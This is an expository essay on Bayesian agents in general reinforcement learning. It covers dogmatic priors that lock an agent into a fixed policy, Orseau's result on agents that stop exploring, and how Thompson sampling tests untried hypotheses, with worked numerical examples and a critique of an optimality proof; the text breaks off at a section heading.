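# Thompson sampling and deceptive hypotheses in general reinforcement learning

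## Bayesian agents and priors that stop them exploring

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and learns from many such exchanges what to do. General reinforcement learning drops most of the usual simplifying assumptions, so the agent may see only part of its surroundings, events from long ago may still matter, and some mistakes may be permanent. One natural design for such an agent is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and revises these probabilities as data come in.

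A Bayesian agent's actions determine what data it sees. If it falsely believes that an action is ruinous, it will avoid that action and never see the evidence that would correct the belief. An agent can overcome this problem with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options of unknown quality. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it for a while as if it were true. But it may draw a hypothesis that is false in some worse way, and it will then act on that one for just as long. How large is this risk, and can an agent reduce it without losing the benefit of sampling?

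### Hypotheses, weights and values

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent chooses an action a_t from a finite set at each time step t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history.

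A hypothesis ν (called an "environment" in the technical papers) is a complete rule for how the world responds to the agent, giving the probability of each percept after any history and any action. It may describe a slot machine, a chess opponent, or a world that behaves normally for a million steps and then changes. It also has to specify what would happen after actions that the agent never takes, and much of what follows depends on that requirement.

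The agent starts with a countable class of hypotheses, which the theory assumes to contain the true one, μ. Each hypothesis has a positive prior weight w(ν). The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average of them all:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

After a history h the agent updates each weight to a posterior weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the percepts in h, taking the actions as fixed. Suppose a hypothesis starts at weight 0.1 and assigns probability 0.8 to the percepts that follow, while the rest of the class assigns them 0.4 on average. The mixture then assigns them 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the hypothesis's weight rises to 0.08/0.44, or about 0.18. The weight changes only by the ratio of the hypothesis's probability to the mixture's, so a hypothesis that predicts exactly as the mixture does keeps its weight however much data arrive.

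To compare policies the agent needs a measure of future reward. A discount function gives each step k a weight γ_k, with a finite sum, and Γ_t is the total weight of all steps from t onwards. The value of policy π under hypothesis ν after history h is

V(π, ν; h) = (1/Γ_t) · (expected sum of γ_k · r_k over all steps k from t onwards)

Dividing by Γ_t keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.3 is as good as a reward of 0.3 at every step. A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises V(π, ξ; h), the expected reward under the whole mixture. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general agent. Its class contains all computable hypotheses, and it weights each by 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program describing it, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and its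 interest is theoretical.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t is at most ε, so rewards after those k steps carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where γ_k = γ^k for a constant γ, this ratio is γ^k. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, then k must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so the effective horizon is 459 steps. Two policies that agree for the next 459 steps can therefore differ in value by at most 0.01.

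With geometric discounting, the horizon stays at 459 steps throughout the agent's life, but with other discount functions it can grow. If γ_k is 1/k², the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99 times the agent's age, so at step 1,000 the agent looks about 99,000 steps ahead. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for allowing such functions, partly on the grounds that people also generally become less short-sighted as they age.

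### What an agent learns from its own actions

Bayesian prediction works very well when the predictor only observes, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. A weather forecaster who predicts sun still sees the rain. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor with a universal prior (one that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis) makes only a limited number of errors on any computable binary sequence, and that choosing a different universal prior changes this number by at most a constant. A bad prior causes extra errors at first, but the data then correct for it.

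An acting agent keeps part of this guarantee. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any policy π that the agent actually follows,

V(π, ξ; h) − V(π, μ; h) → 0

with probability one. In words, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth. The reason is that ξ contains μ with weight w(μ), and so always gives the history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If the mixture went on predicting badly, the ratio of the two probabilities would sink towards zero and break through that floor.

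The guarantee is "on-policy", meaning that it covers only the policy π that the agent follows. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) already traced the difficulty for AIXI and related agents to the difference between passive and active learning. A Bayesian agent can perfectly predict every percept it receives and still be wrong about what another action would have brought, because none of those percepts give it evidence about that. The same gap appears in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), which studies Bayesian agents that also predict their own actions. Their predictions converge if the hypothesis class contains the truth, but the agents are only guaranteed to come close to a best response to their subjective beliefs, which may not be a best response to the true environment.

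A Bayes-optimal agent explores when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has two buttons. It knows that the left button always gives a reward of 0.3. It believes that the right button always gives 0, with probability 0.95, or always gives 1, with probability 0.05. If the agent can return to the left button after getting 0, the normalized discounted value of trying the right button is 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 in the bad case and 1 in the good case. The average is 0.332, compared with 0.3 for always pressing left, so the agent presses the right button once and learns which hypothesis is true.

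Now change the pessimistic hypothesis slightly, so that a single press of the right button sets every later reward to 0 on both buttons. Pressing is now worth 0.05, and staying is still worth 0.3. The agent never presses. If the optimistic hypothesis is in fact true, the agent loses 0.7 per step for ever, while its predictions about the left button remain flawless. (The ruin need not literally be eternal. A spell of zero reward lasting one effective horizon, 459 steps, brings the value of pressing to about 0.053, and the agent still stays put.)

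### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved a general theorem about this kind of lock-in. For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent follows π as long as it expects π to yield a value above ε. They call it the dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to π, as if to an arbitrary ideology, since it expects a bad outcome if it deviates.

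The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one hypothesis, which I'll label η here only by its formula: as long as every action so far is the one that π prescribes, η gives each percept exactly the probability that ξ gives it. After the first action that departs from π, η predicts reward 0 at every step for ever. Because π is computable, η belongs to the class of hypotheses that a universal prior has to cover anyway. The new mixture is

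ξ′ = ½ · η + (ε/2) · ξ

Every hypothesis that had positive weight in ξ still has positive weight in ξ′, merely scaled down, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture. (The two coefficients add up to less than 1. The theory permits this, and the posterior weights rescale themselves.)

Suppose now that the agent has obeyed π throughout some history h. On such a history η and ξ predicted identically, so η(h) = ξ(h), and the common factor cancels in the update rule. The posterior weight of η is

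½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Neither number depends on h. After ten obedient steps or ten billion, the agent is exactly as sure of the punishment as it was after the first, because nothing it has seen could count for or against it. With ε = 0.05 the weight of η stays at about 0.952.

What does the agent expect from its two options? If it obeys, η and ξ agree about everything that follows, so the expected value is V(π, ξ; h), and by assumption this exceeds ε. If it deviates, it expects 0 under η, and under ξ it can hope for at most 1, the largest value there is. Weighted together, deviation is worth at most

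1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Obedience is therefore the only optimal action, and the same reasoning applies again at the next step. With ε = 0.05 the agent keeps to a policy from which it expects 0.06, though some other action might in truth pay 1 every time. It breaks away only if it comes to expect almost nothing from obedience, when it has little left to lose.

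Leike's thesis gives a second version of the proof that does not use ξ as a separate hypothesis. Each hypothesis ν gets a twin that behaves like ν under π and punishes any departure from π, and the prior shifts most of ν's weight to the twin. For ε = 0.05 the twins outweigh the originals by at least 19 to 1, and following π never changes these odds. The belief that departures will be punished can therefore be spread over the whole class, so an engineer might not be able to remove it by deleting one peculiar hypothesis. Learning which ν is right does not remove it either.

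A dogmatic prior can make an agent perform badly even in simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives reward 1 for each correct guess. Its prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, so its average reward is one third, worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with fixed odds, a dogmatic prior can keep it playing any machine with a positive average payout. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any ε > 0, some universal prior makes AIXI's total discounted reward match that policy's to within ε in every environment.

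In some environments, a prior cannot permanently stop certain agents from exploring. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. An agent that knows its environment is ergodic knows that no mistake is permanent. If its effective horizon also keeps growing, the reward it loses by searching the whole environment becomes negligible relative to future reward, and the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best policy for the true environment. Leike notes that an agent with a bounded horizon, such as the constant 459 steps above, can get stuck even in an ergodic Markov decision process.

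One objection is that the prior is contrived and nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. Under a plain simplicity prior, the mirror image of η, which gives reward 1 forever after any departure from π, takes about as many bits to write down as η does, so the two should roughly offset each other. I think this is a fair reason to doubt that the extreme case is likely, but a weaker objection to the theorem.

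A natural prior is hard to define. Requiring a short translation to and from an ordinary prior does not rule out the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.05, expressing any ordinary hypothesis under the dogmatic prior takes only five extra bits, and translating in the other direction takes little more than the length of a description of π, which is short if π is simple. Passive prediction does not need a definition of a natural prior because the data correct a bad one, but an acting agent can keep its prior's bias for life.

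### Orseau's result: agents that stop exploring under any prior

Five years before the dogmatic prior was introduced, Orseau had shown that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, a standard that does not depend on the choice of prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy converges to the best value attainable from its current situation. Hutter (2000) had claimed in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that AIXI meets this standard for every problem of relevance. He later conjectured that it meets a weaker version, in which the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. Orseau refuted the conjecture, and his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable hypotheses.

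Leike's thesis gives a short form of the argument, using a world μ with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of ½ at every step. The exploratory action leads into a corridor with no reward. The corridor is so long that, for an agent entering at step t, only 1/t of the discounted weight lies beyond its end. At a discount of 0.99, an agent that enters at step 1,000 goes 688 steps without reward.

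Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent in this world kept entering the corridor forever. Each time it enters at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks to 0. By on-policy learning, its estimate of that value must also shrink to 0. But the world μ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Under μ the agent could get ½ at every step by playing safe, so its estimate, which is its expected value under the mixture, is never below w(μ)/2 (0.005 if w(μ) is 0.01). This is a contradiction, so the agent enters the corridor only finitely often.

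A second world could match μ until after the agent's last visit and then change so that the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it keeps collecting ½ forever while 1 is available. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because at some point the agent judges that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

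Orseau's theorem does not depend on a specially chosen prior, so the objection to the dogmatic prior does not apply. It does require a world that changes after the agent has stopped exploring, and it is unclear how much such worlds should count. Given the agent's prior, stopping maximized expected reward, and anyone who trusts that prior should want the agent to stop. Asymptotic optimality instead requires the agent to eventually do well in every world of the class, including those to which it gave very little weight. Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent can achieve the averaged version of this for some discount functions, including geometric discounting, by adding deliberate exploration to a design similar to AIXI. Thompson sampling explores through its random draws of hypotheses.

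### Threatening and promising hypotheses

The hypothesis η in the dogmatic prior and the belief that the corridor will always be empty are both deceptive hypotheses. A hypothesis is deceptive if it fits all the data so far but is false about actions the agent has not tried or situations it has not met. This requires no intent to mislead, only that the false part of the hypothesis has not been tested. If something chose the errors in order to steer the agent, the hypothesis is also malign, which raises separate questions about where such hypotheses would come from and how much weight they would have.

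Deceptive hypotheses can be threatening or promising. A threatening hypothesis falsely predicts ruin from an untried action, as η does, while a promising one falsely predicts great reward. Leike makes a similar distinction when he explains why Thompson sampling learns, separating hypotheses that overestimate what the agent can achieve in the true world from those that underestimate it. An agent that acts on an overestimate tends to discover the error, because its rewards fall short of the prediction. An agent that acts on an underestimate may never discover it, because the hypothesis can be accurate along the cautious path it leads the agent to take.

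A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore avoid an action indefinitely because of a hypothesis that the action is disastrous, and it tests a promising hypothesis only when the expected gain outweighs the possible loss. In the two-button example, suppose the left button pays 0.3 and the agent gives weight p to the hypothesis that the right button pays 1. If the agent can go back after a disappointment, it tries the right button whenever p is above roughly 0.0043. If its other hypothesis is that one press permanently ends all reward, p has to exceed 0.3. An agent with p = 0.01 would try the right button in the first case but not in the second.

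That protection comes from averaging over hypotheses, and a Thompson sampling agent loses it by acting on a single sampled hypothesis. If the promise has a weight of 0.01, the agent draws it one time in a hundred and then presses the button, because pressing carries no risk under that hypothesis. If the button does ruin everything, the first press reveals that the promise was false, but too late for the agent to use the information.

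## How Thompson sampling tests a dogmatic belief

A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior stays obedient because it weighs a small chance of better rewards against a large chance of ruin. An agent using Thompson sampling doesn't make that comparison. It acts on one sampled hypothesis at a time, so it eventually acts on one under which disobeying earns more reward.

### The algorithm

Leike and colleagues study a version of Thompson sampling that can be written in three lines. It takes a prior, a discount function, and a sequence of positive numbers ε_t that decreases towards 0.

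1. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for ever.
2. Draw a hypothesis ρ at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight w(ρ | h).
3. Follow the best policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, where t is the step at which the draw takes place.

In line 2, a hypothesis with weight 0.2 has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, and a hypothesis that the data have refuted has weight 0 and is never drawn. Line 3 fixes the sampling period, the run of steps for which the agent follows the policy that would be best if the drawn hypothesis ρ were true. The agent can still react to percepts during this period, because a policy gives an action for every history. The next draw uses weights updated on everything the agent has seen.

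The sampling period lasts one effective horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and ε_t = 0.01. The period lengthens slowly as ε_t falls, reaching 917 steps at ε_t = 0.0001.

The algorithm explores only through the draw in line 2, with no bonus for novelty and no random actions. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, contrasts it with a Bayes-optimal agent, which averages the hypotheses and finds the best policy for the average. Thompson sampling instead finds the best policy for each hypothesis and then averages the policies. When the agent draws a hypothesis, its chance of taking an action is therefore the total weight of the hypotheses under which that action is best.

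### From drug trials to general environments

In 1933, Thompson wanted to run a trial of two drugs in which as few patients as possible got the worse one. As Ortega and Braun (2013) recount in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, he proposed giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. If the data so far give a probability of 0.8 that the first drug is better, 80% of the next patients should get it and 20% should get the other. A good drug that did badly at first by chance is then still given to some patients, and their results can correct the mistake. A doctor who always prescribed the drug that currently looked better might never discover the mistake.

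In 2000, Strens extended the method to Markov decision processes by having the agent draw a model of the whole process. He proposed keeping the drawn model for one episode, or for roughly as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Line 3 of the algorithm uses the second option.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) extended the method to general environments, in which the next percept may depend on the entire history. Its "Bayesian control rule" draws a new hypothesis at every step. The paper tested the rule on a 7×7 grid where reaching a goal square gives a reward of 2.5 and crossing certain one-way membranes gives 1, so an agent can keep crossing membranes and neglect the goal. Over ten runs the rule reached an average reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning, an older method with an explicit exploration bonus, reached 0.306 at the best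 of three settings of that bonus. This is some evidence that sampling helps agents escape ordinary suboptimal behaviour, but the test was mild because an agent can leave every part of the grid and the prior did not favour any policy.

### A two-hypothesis example

The following example and its numbers are invented to show the mechanism. An agent can obey or deviate, and it considers two hypotheses.

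| Hypothesis | Weight | Reward for obeying | Reward for deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic (η) | 0.9901 | 0.5 | 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does |
| True (μ) | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The dogmatic prior produces these weights when ε = 0.01 and the rest of the mixture is μ alone. The odds are exactly 100 to 1.

A Bayes-optimal agent values deviation at 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009, and obedience at 0.5, so it obeys. Both hypotheses predict the 0.5 reward it then receives, so their weights don't change and it makes the same choice at the next step. It never deviates, and at every step it earns 0.4 less than it would by deviating.

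Suppose the agent uses Thompson sampling with a discount factor of 0.99 and ε_t fixed at 0.01. This is a simplification, since the algorithm requires ε_t to fall to 0. Each draw gives η with probability 100/101 and μ with probability 1/101. After drawing η, the agent obeys for 459 steps, learns nothing, and draws again. On average, it first draws μ on the 101st attempt, after about 46,000 steps. Half of such agents draw μ by the 70th attempt, and about one in twenty needs more than 300.

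When μ does come up, the agent deviates and receives 0.9. The dogmatic hypothesis gave that reward probability 0, so the update rule multiplies its weight by 0, and μ is left with a weight of 1. A single reward has refuted the dogma, and from then on the agent collects 0.9 at every step. (With noisy rewards it would need more evidence, and it has the rest of the 459 steps in which to gather it.)

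A falling ε_t makes the wait longer but doesn't change the outcome. If ε_t stays at 0.01 up to step 100 and equals 1/t afterwards, the first hundred periods take roughly 103,000 steps, compared with 45,900 for a constant ε_t of 0.01.

Thompson sampling has a large long-run benefit, but discounting from the first step nearly removes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards 46,000 steps away have almost no weight, so sampling has a value of about 0.504 in the true world, compared with 0.5 for permanent obedience. Under the agent's own mixture, the expected value of sampling is only about 0.495, because the agent is 99% sure that a draw of μ will lead to ruin. An agent that trusted its prior completely would therefore not choose to sample.

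The case for sampling has to rest on doubt about the prior. Ortega and Braun make a similar argument in their 2013 paper. An agent that maximises expected reward must settle on a complete policy before its first interaction, when it has no evidence that its prior or its model is adequate, and they call this "a very risky bet". In the example, the agent that makes this bet loses it permanently. But sampling is risky too, because if η had been the true hypothesis, the same draw of μ would have ruined the sampling agent.

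### Why the untested rival keeps its weight

η and μ assign the same probabilities to everything an obedient agent sees, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of η. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore makes the same decision every time, while a Thompson-sampling agent has a 1/101 chance of drawing μ each time it samples. The probability of not drawing μ in n draws is (100/101)^n, which is 37% for 100 draws and about 1 in 21,000 for 1,000.

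The severity of the predicted punishment does not affect the chance that Thompson sampling tests a dogmatic hypothesis, because the draw depends only on the hypotheses' weights. Only a large weight on the dogmatic hypothesis can delay the test. Severity matters a great deal to a Bayes-optimal agent, although even a slight predicted punishment is enough to stop it from deviating. If η predicted only a permanent drop from 0.5 to 0.49, the agent would value deviation at about 0.494 and still obey.

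All this assumes that the agent updates its weights only on percepts, not on its own actions. In their first paper, Ortega and Braun begin with an agent that updates on both, but they reject it because an agent's own choices carry no information about the environment. In the example, such an agent would take its own obedience as evidence for the dogma. The best policy under μ never obeys, so if the agent drew η and obeyed once, it would count its obedience as an event that was impossible under μ, and the weight of μ would fall to 0.

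With more than two hypotheses, the weight of the true one, μ, can move up and down as the others gain or lose weight. Leike and colleagues rely on a known result that, with probability one, this weight w(μ | h) does not converge to 0. When μ generates the percepts, 1/w(μ | h) never increases in expectation, and a positive quantity with that property converges to a finite value. The chance of drawing μ therefore stays above some positive value, so the agent keeps drawing it.

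The agent can also refute η by sampling a false hypothesis. Suppose it considered one under which deviating gives a reward of 0.8. Sampling that hypothesis would lead it to deviate, and the resulting reward of 0.9 would refute both that hypothesis and η. The time it takes to deviate therefore depends on the combined weight of all the hypotheses under which deviating is best.

Leike gives this as the intuition for why Thompson sampling works in general. He distinguishes hypotheses that overestimate what the agent can achieve, hypotheses that underestimate it, and "good" hypotheses, whose best policy is close to optimal in the true world. When the agent draws a good hypothesis, it tends to earn more reward than the underestimating hypotheses predicted, and these lose weight. He adds that the argument is easy to make exact only when the environments are deterministic. In a random environment,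 high or low rewards may be luck, and his proof for that case takes a different route.

Ortega and Braun had already seen that sampling must deal with hypotheses that agree on everything the agent currently does. In one of their illustrations, two hypotheses make the same predictions in one region and different ones in another. The agent gathers no evidence to distinguish them until it follows a policy that leads to the second region for long enough to get there. Ortega and Braun proved that the control rule converges to the right policy, but only for a finite class of hypotheses and under two further conditions. The first is a stability requirement on how evidence accumulates, which they compare to ergodicity. The second, "consistency", requires any hypothesis that cannot be told apart from the true one while the agent follows the true one's policy to recommend that same policy.

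A dogmatic hypothesis η and its rival μ violate the consistency condition. If η were true, an agent that obeyed it could never distinguish it from μ, yet the two recommend opposite actions. So Ortega and Braun's theorem does not cover the case in which lock-in is the problem. Leike and colleagues' later theorem needs neither condition and allows an infinite class of hypotheses.

### How the division into hypotheses sets the wait

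If a hypothesis's weight stays constant, the average number of draws until it first comes up is one divided by that weight. A rival with a weight of one in a million takes a million draws on average, or 459 million steps at 459 steps per draw. These weights depend on how the designer divides the mixture into hypotheses, a choice that makes no difference to a Bayes-optimal agent.

The Bayes-optimal agent uses only the mixture ξ, so two designers who write the same ξ as an average of different hypotheses build the same agent. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one of the hypotheses, so its behavior also depends on which hypotheses make up the mixture.

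In the example, ξ is 0.9901 · η + 0.0099 · μ. This average is itself a hypothesis. It describes a world in which a hidden lottery before the first step decides whether deviation is ruinous, with odds of 100 to 1 that it is. The best policy under this hypothesis is to obey, for the same reasons the Bayes-optimal agent does. Suppose the designer adds ξ to the class with weight 1 − δ and divides the remaining δ between η and μ in their old proportion. The overall mixture is (1 − δ) · ξ + δ · ξ, which is still ξ, so its predictions don't change. But the agent now draws μ with probability δ/101, so the designer can make the wait for μ as long as they like by shrinking δ. With δ = 0.01, the first draw of μ takes 10,100 attempts on average, or about 4.6 million steps. With δ at one in a million, it takes 101 million attempts, or about 46 billion steps.

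Evidence never lowers the weight of ξ in this class, because ξ always makes the same predictions as the mixture. When the agent finally deviates, the outcome changes what ξ predicts without refuting it. After a reward of 0.9, ξ implies that the lottery came out in favour of μ, so its best policy from then on is to deviate. Adding ξ to the class therefore delays the test of the dogma but does no harm afterwards.

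Leike and colleagues point out that the standard class for AIXI, which also includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, contains its own mixture ξ. The designer can give ξ a prior weight as close to 1 as desired, and Thompson sampling then acts Bayes-optimally most of the time. They mention this as a merit, because the expected reward under the agent's own prior comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the prior is dogmatic, however, the agent also obeys the dogma most of the time.

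Grouping hypotheses affects the agent's behavior only when they recommend different policies. If η were split into a thousand versions that all recommend obedience after every history, their total weight would still be 0.9901 and the agent would behave as before. Merging η with μ does change its behavior, because the agent then follows the one policy that is optimal for their weighted average instead of choosing at random between two policies. Whoever defines the class chooses the grouping, perhaps without noticing, since "deviation is almost certainly ruinous" can be written as one hypothesis with a random element or as two hypotheses with unequal weights.

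Keeping hypotheses separate has its own drawback, which Leike and colleagues show with a set of slot machines. In each of n possible worlds, the first machine pays 1 − ε, one other machine, different in each world, pays 1, and the rest pay 0. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays the first machine and loses only ε per step. Thompson sampling never plays the first machine, because it is not the best in any world, and tries about n/2 others before it finds the one that pays 1. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.005, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 5 units of reward over the first 1,000 steps, while Thompson sampling loses about 500, even if it draws a new hypothesis after every failure.

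If the designer added ξ to this class with a weight near 1, the agent would mostly play the first machine and avoid most of that loss. But the same change that prevents a pointless search among slot machines also keeps the agent acting on a dogmatic belief for billions of steps. Which effect matters more depends on whether the untried actions are as bad as the prior implies, and the agent cannot learn that without trying them.

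## What the optimality theorem proves and assumes

In the two-hypothesis example, one reward was enough to refute the dogma. Most worlds are noisier, and evidence against some false hypotheses never appears. Leike and colleagues state a guarantee meant to cover these cases too. It applies to any countable class of hypotheses that contains the true one, even if parts of the world are hidden and some mistakes are permanent.

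### The theorem

Let V*(μ; h) be the highest value that any policy can reach from history h onwards if μ is true, and let π_T be the Thompson-sampling policy. The agent's shortfall at h is

V*(μ; h) − V(π_T, μ; h)

According to the theorem, if μ belongs to the class, the expected shortfall at step t goes to 0 as t grows. The expectation averages over the histories the agent might produce by acting in μ. The shortfall always lies between 0 and 1, so when its average is small, large values are unlikely. For example, if the expected shortfall at some step is 0.0001, the chance that the shortfall exceeds 0.01 is at most 1%.

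Both values start from h, so losses from earlier mistakes don't count. An agent in a trap can have a shortfall of 0, because the best policy does no better there. The theorem gives no time by which the shortfall will be small. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for classes this large.

### How the proof works

The proof compares hypotheses by their predictions. For a given policy and window of future steps, the distance D between two hypotheses is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes in that window. If D is 0.02, their estimates of the value that the policy collects within the window differ by at most 0.02.

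The first step extends on-policy learning from the true hypothesis to the whole class. For every hypothesis ν in the class, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that if ν were true, the mixture's predictions about the agent's future would converge to those of ν. So if the data came from the mixture itself, the average distance between a hypothesis and the mixture, weighted by the posterior, would go to 0 in expectation. The data really come from μ, but because μ has weight w(μ) in the mixture, the expectation under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the expectation under the mixture. If w(μ) is 0.01, that is a factor of 100, which can delay convergence but not prevent it.

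Meanwhile, the weights converge. Under the mixture, the expected weight of a hypothesis after the next percept equals its present weight, and a bounded quantity with this property converges with probability one. Because μ is part of the mixture, any event with probability one under the mixture also has probability one under μ. So from some point on, a finite set of hypotheses that includes μ holds all but a small fraction δ of the weight, and no weight in the set tends to 0. Let w_min be the lowest weight that any member of the set has from then on.

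So far, the proof has shown only that the agent predicts well under its actual behavior, which is a random blend of the best policies for many hypotheses. It must then extend this to each policy in the blend. Suppose two hypotheses differ by d about what would happen under the best policy for ν, where ν is in the finite set. The agent draws ν with probability at least w_min, so the two hypotheses also differ by at least w_min · d about what happens under the agent's actual behavior. Differences from other draws cannot cancel this one, because which hypothesis gives a particular history more probability depends only on the percepts, not on how the agent chose its actions.

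Leike and colleagues use w_min² instead of w_min because they also consider windows that begin partway through one sampling period and run into the next. The agent follows a single policy throughout such a window only if it draws the same hypothesis twice in a row. With w_min = 0.1, predictions accurate to 0.0001 about the agent's own behavior are accurate to 0.01 about each surviving policy. With w_min = 0.001, predictions about the agent's own behavior must be accurate to 0.00000001 to reach the same accuracy about each policy.

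Now let the agent draw ρ. Write π_μ and π_ρ for the best policies under μ and ρ, and let 3β be the remaining disagreement between μ and ρ about either policy, of which β allows for rewards beyond the window. Then

value of π_μ under μ ≤ value of π_μ under ρ + 3β

value of π_μ under ρ ≤ value of π_ρ under ρ

value of π_ρ under ρ ≤ value of π_ρ under μ + 3β

The middle line holds because π_ρ is by definition the best policy under ρ. Together the lines show that π_ρ, which the agent follows, earns within 6β of the best possible value in the true world. The argument fails with probability at most 6δ, and both β and δ can be arbitrarily small if t is large enough.

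Nearly all of the proof requires the true environment μ to be in the class. The bound on prediction errors divides by w(μ), and the comparison between π_μ and π_ρ requires the weight of μ to stay above 0. The proof therefore does not cover classes with a continuous parameter, such as every possible payout rate of a slot machine, because each hypothesis in them usually has prior weight 0.

### Which false hypotheses survive

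The proof does not show that the agent learns which hypothesis is true. Suppose a button gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent could get 0.5 elsewhere, and under a false hypothesis pressing it ends all reward forever. Leaving the button alone is optimal under both hypotheses, so the agent never presses it, whichever one it draws, and the false hypothesis never loses weight. This does no harm, because both hypotheses lead to the same policy.

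The inequalities allow a false hypothesis to keep a fixed share of the posterior weight only if its errors concern actions outside the policies that the agent keeps drawing. This rules out hypotheses that falsely predict a bad outcome for the truly best policy, as well as those that greatly overstate the value of their own best policy. The remaining hypotheses may be badly wrong about the world, but their best policies have nearly optimal discounted value at the moment of the draw.

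An agent can learn more than this by exploring deliberately. BayesExp, an algorithm from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, has phases in which the agent chooses whatever it expects to learn the most from. Leike and colleagues point out that such an agent comes to predict the results of policies it does not follow, while Thompson sampling explores only by following policies that are optimal under some hypothesis. The BayesExp agent would eventually press the useless button and learn that it was harmless. This would increase its knowledge but not its reward, and pressing the button would be a bad choice if the threat were real.

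The theorem does not establish how long a harmful hypothesis lasts before the agent refutes it, or how much damage it does in the meantime. The proof also allows the agent to draw hypotheses from outside the finite set with probability up to δ, and it does not limit the damage from any one of those draws.

### The steps between two draws

The argument is sound for a window that begins at a draw. Leike and colleagues also apply it to windows that begin later in a sampling period, where it has a gap because the agent's actions since the draw are evidence about which hypothesis it drew. Once the agent has done something that π_μ would never do, the probability that it is following π_μ is 0 until the next draw, so the lower bound of w_min no longer holds.

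An invented example shows that the gap matters. Let the discount factor be 0.5 and let ε_t be 1/t, so that a sampling period beginning at step 1,000,000 lasts 20 steps. The class contains only the true hypothesis μ and a false one, ρ. Every period offers the same choices:

- At the first step the agent goes left or right. Left pays 0.5. Right pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, where the chance of getting 1 is about 0.49975 under μ and 0.50025 under ρ.
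- For the next 11 steps every action pays 0.5.
- For the last 8 steps, an agent that went left receives 1 at each step. An agent that went right finds a switch. Leaving the switch alone pays 0.5 at each step, and pressing it pays 1 under μ and 0 under ρ.

Under ρ, going right gains an average of 0.00025 immediately and loses 0.5 at each of the last 8 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, those losses total only 0.00024 when discounted to the start of the period. So the best policy goes right under ρ and left under μ. Neither policy presses the switch, so the agent never learns what the switch does.

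The coin is the only other source of evidence. Let its bias in a period beginning at step t be t^−0.6, which gives the 0.00025 above. The squares of these biases have a finite sum over all periods, so the agent's tosses can never settle whether ρ is false, and the weight of ρ converges to a positive number. In later periods, let the last stretch begin as soon as the stretch's discounted weight drops below the bias. The stretch then takes up close to 40% of every period.

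The shortfall from following ρ is almost 0 when measured from the draw, as the proof requires, but about 0.5 when measured from the thirteenth step of the period. The probability of this larger shortfall recurring does not go to 0. For this class, the theorem is therefore false as a claim about every time step, though its argument does support the narrower claim that the expected shortfall goes to 0 at the steps where the agent draws.

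The example depends on a small hypothesis class. If the class also contained a hypothesis under which going right and pressing the switch was best, the agent would sooner or later draw it, press the switch, and refute ρ. An agent that resampled at every step would also refute ρ, because it would eventually draw μ while standing next to the switch. Still, the example shows how a false hypothesis can keep causing losses forever. The losses must come late enough in the sampling period that discounting makes them too small to change the decision that leads to them.

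### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

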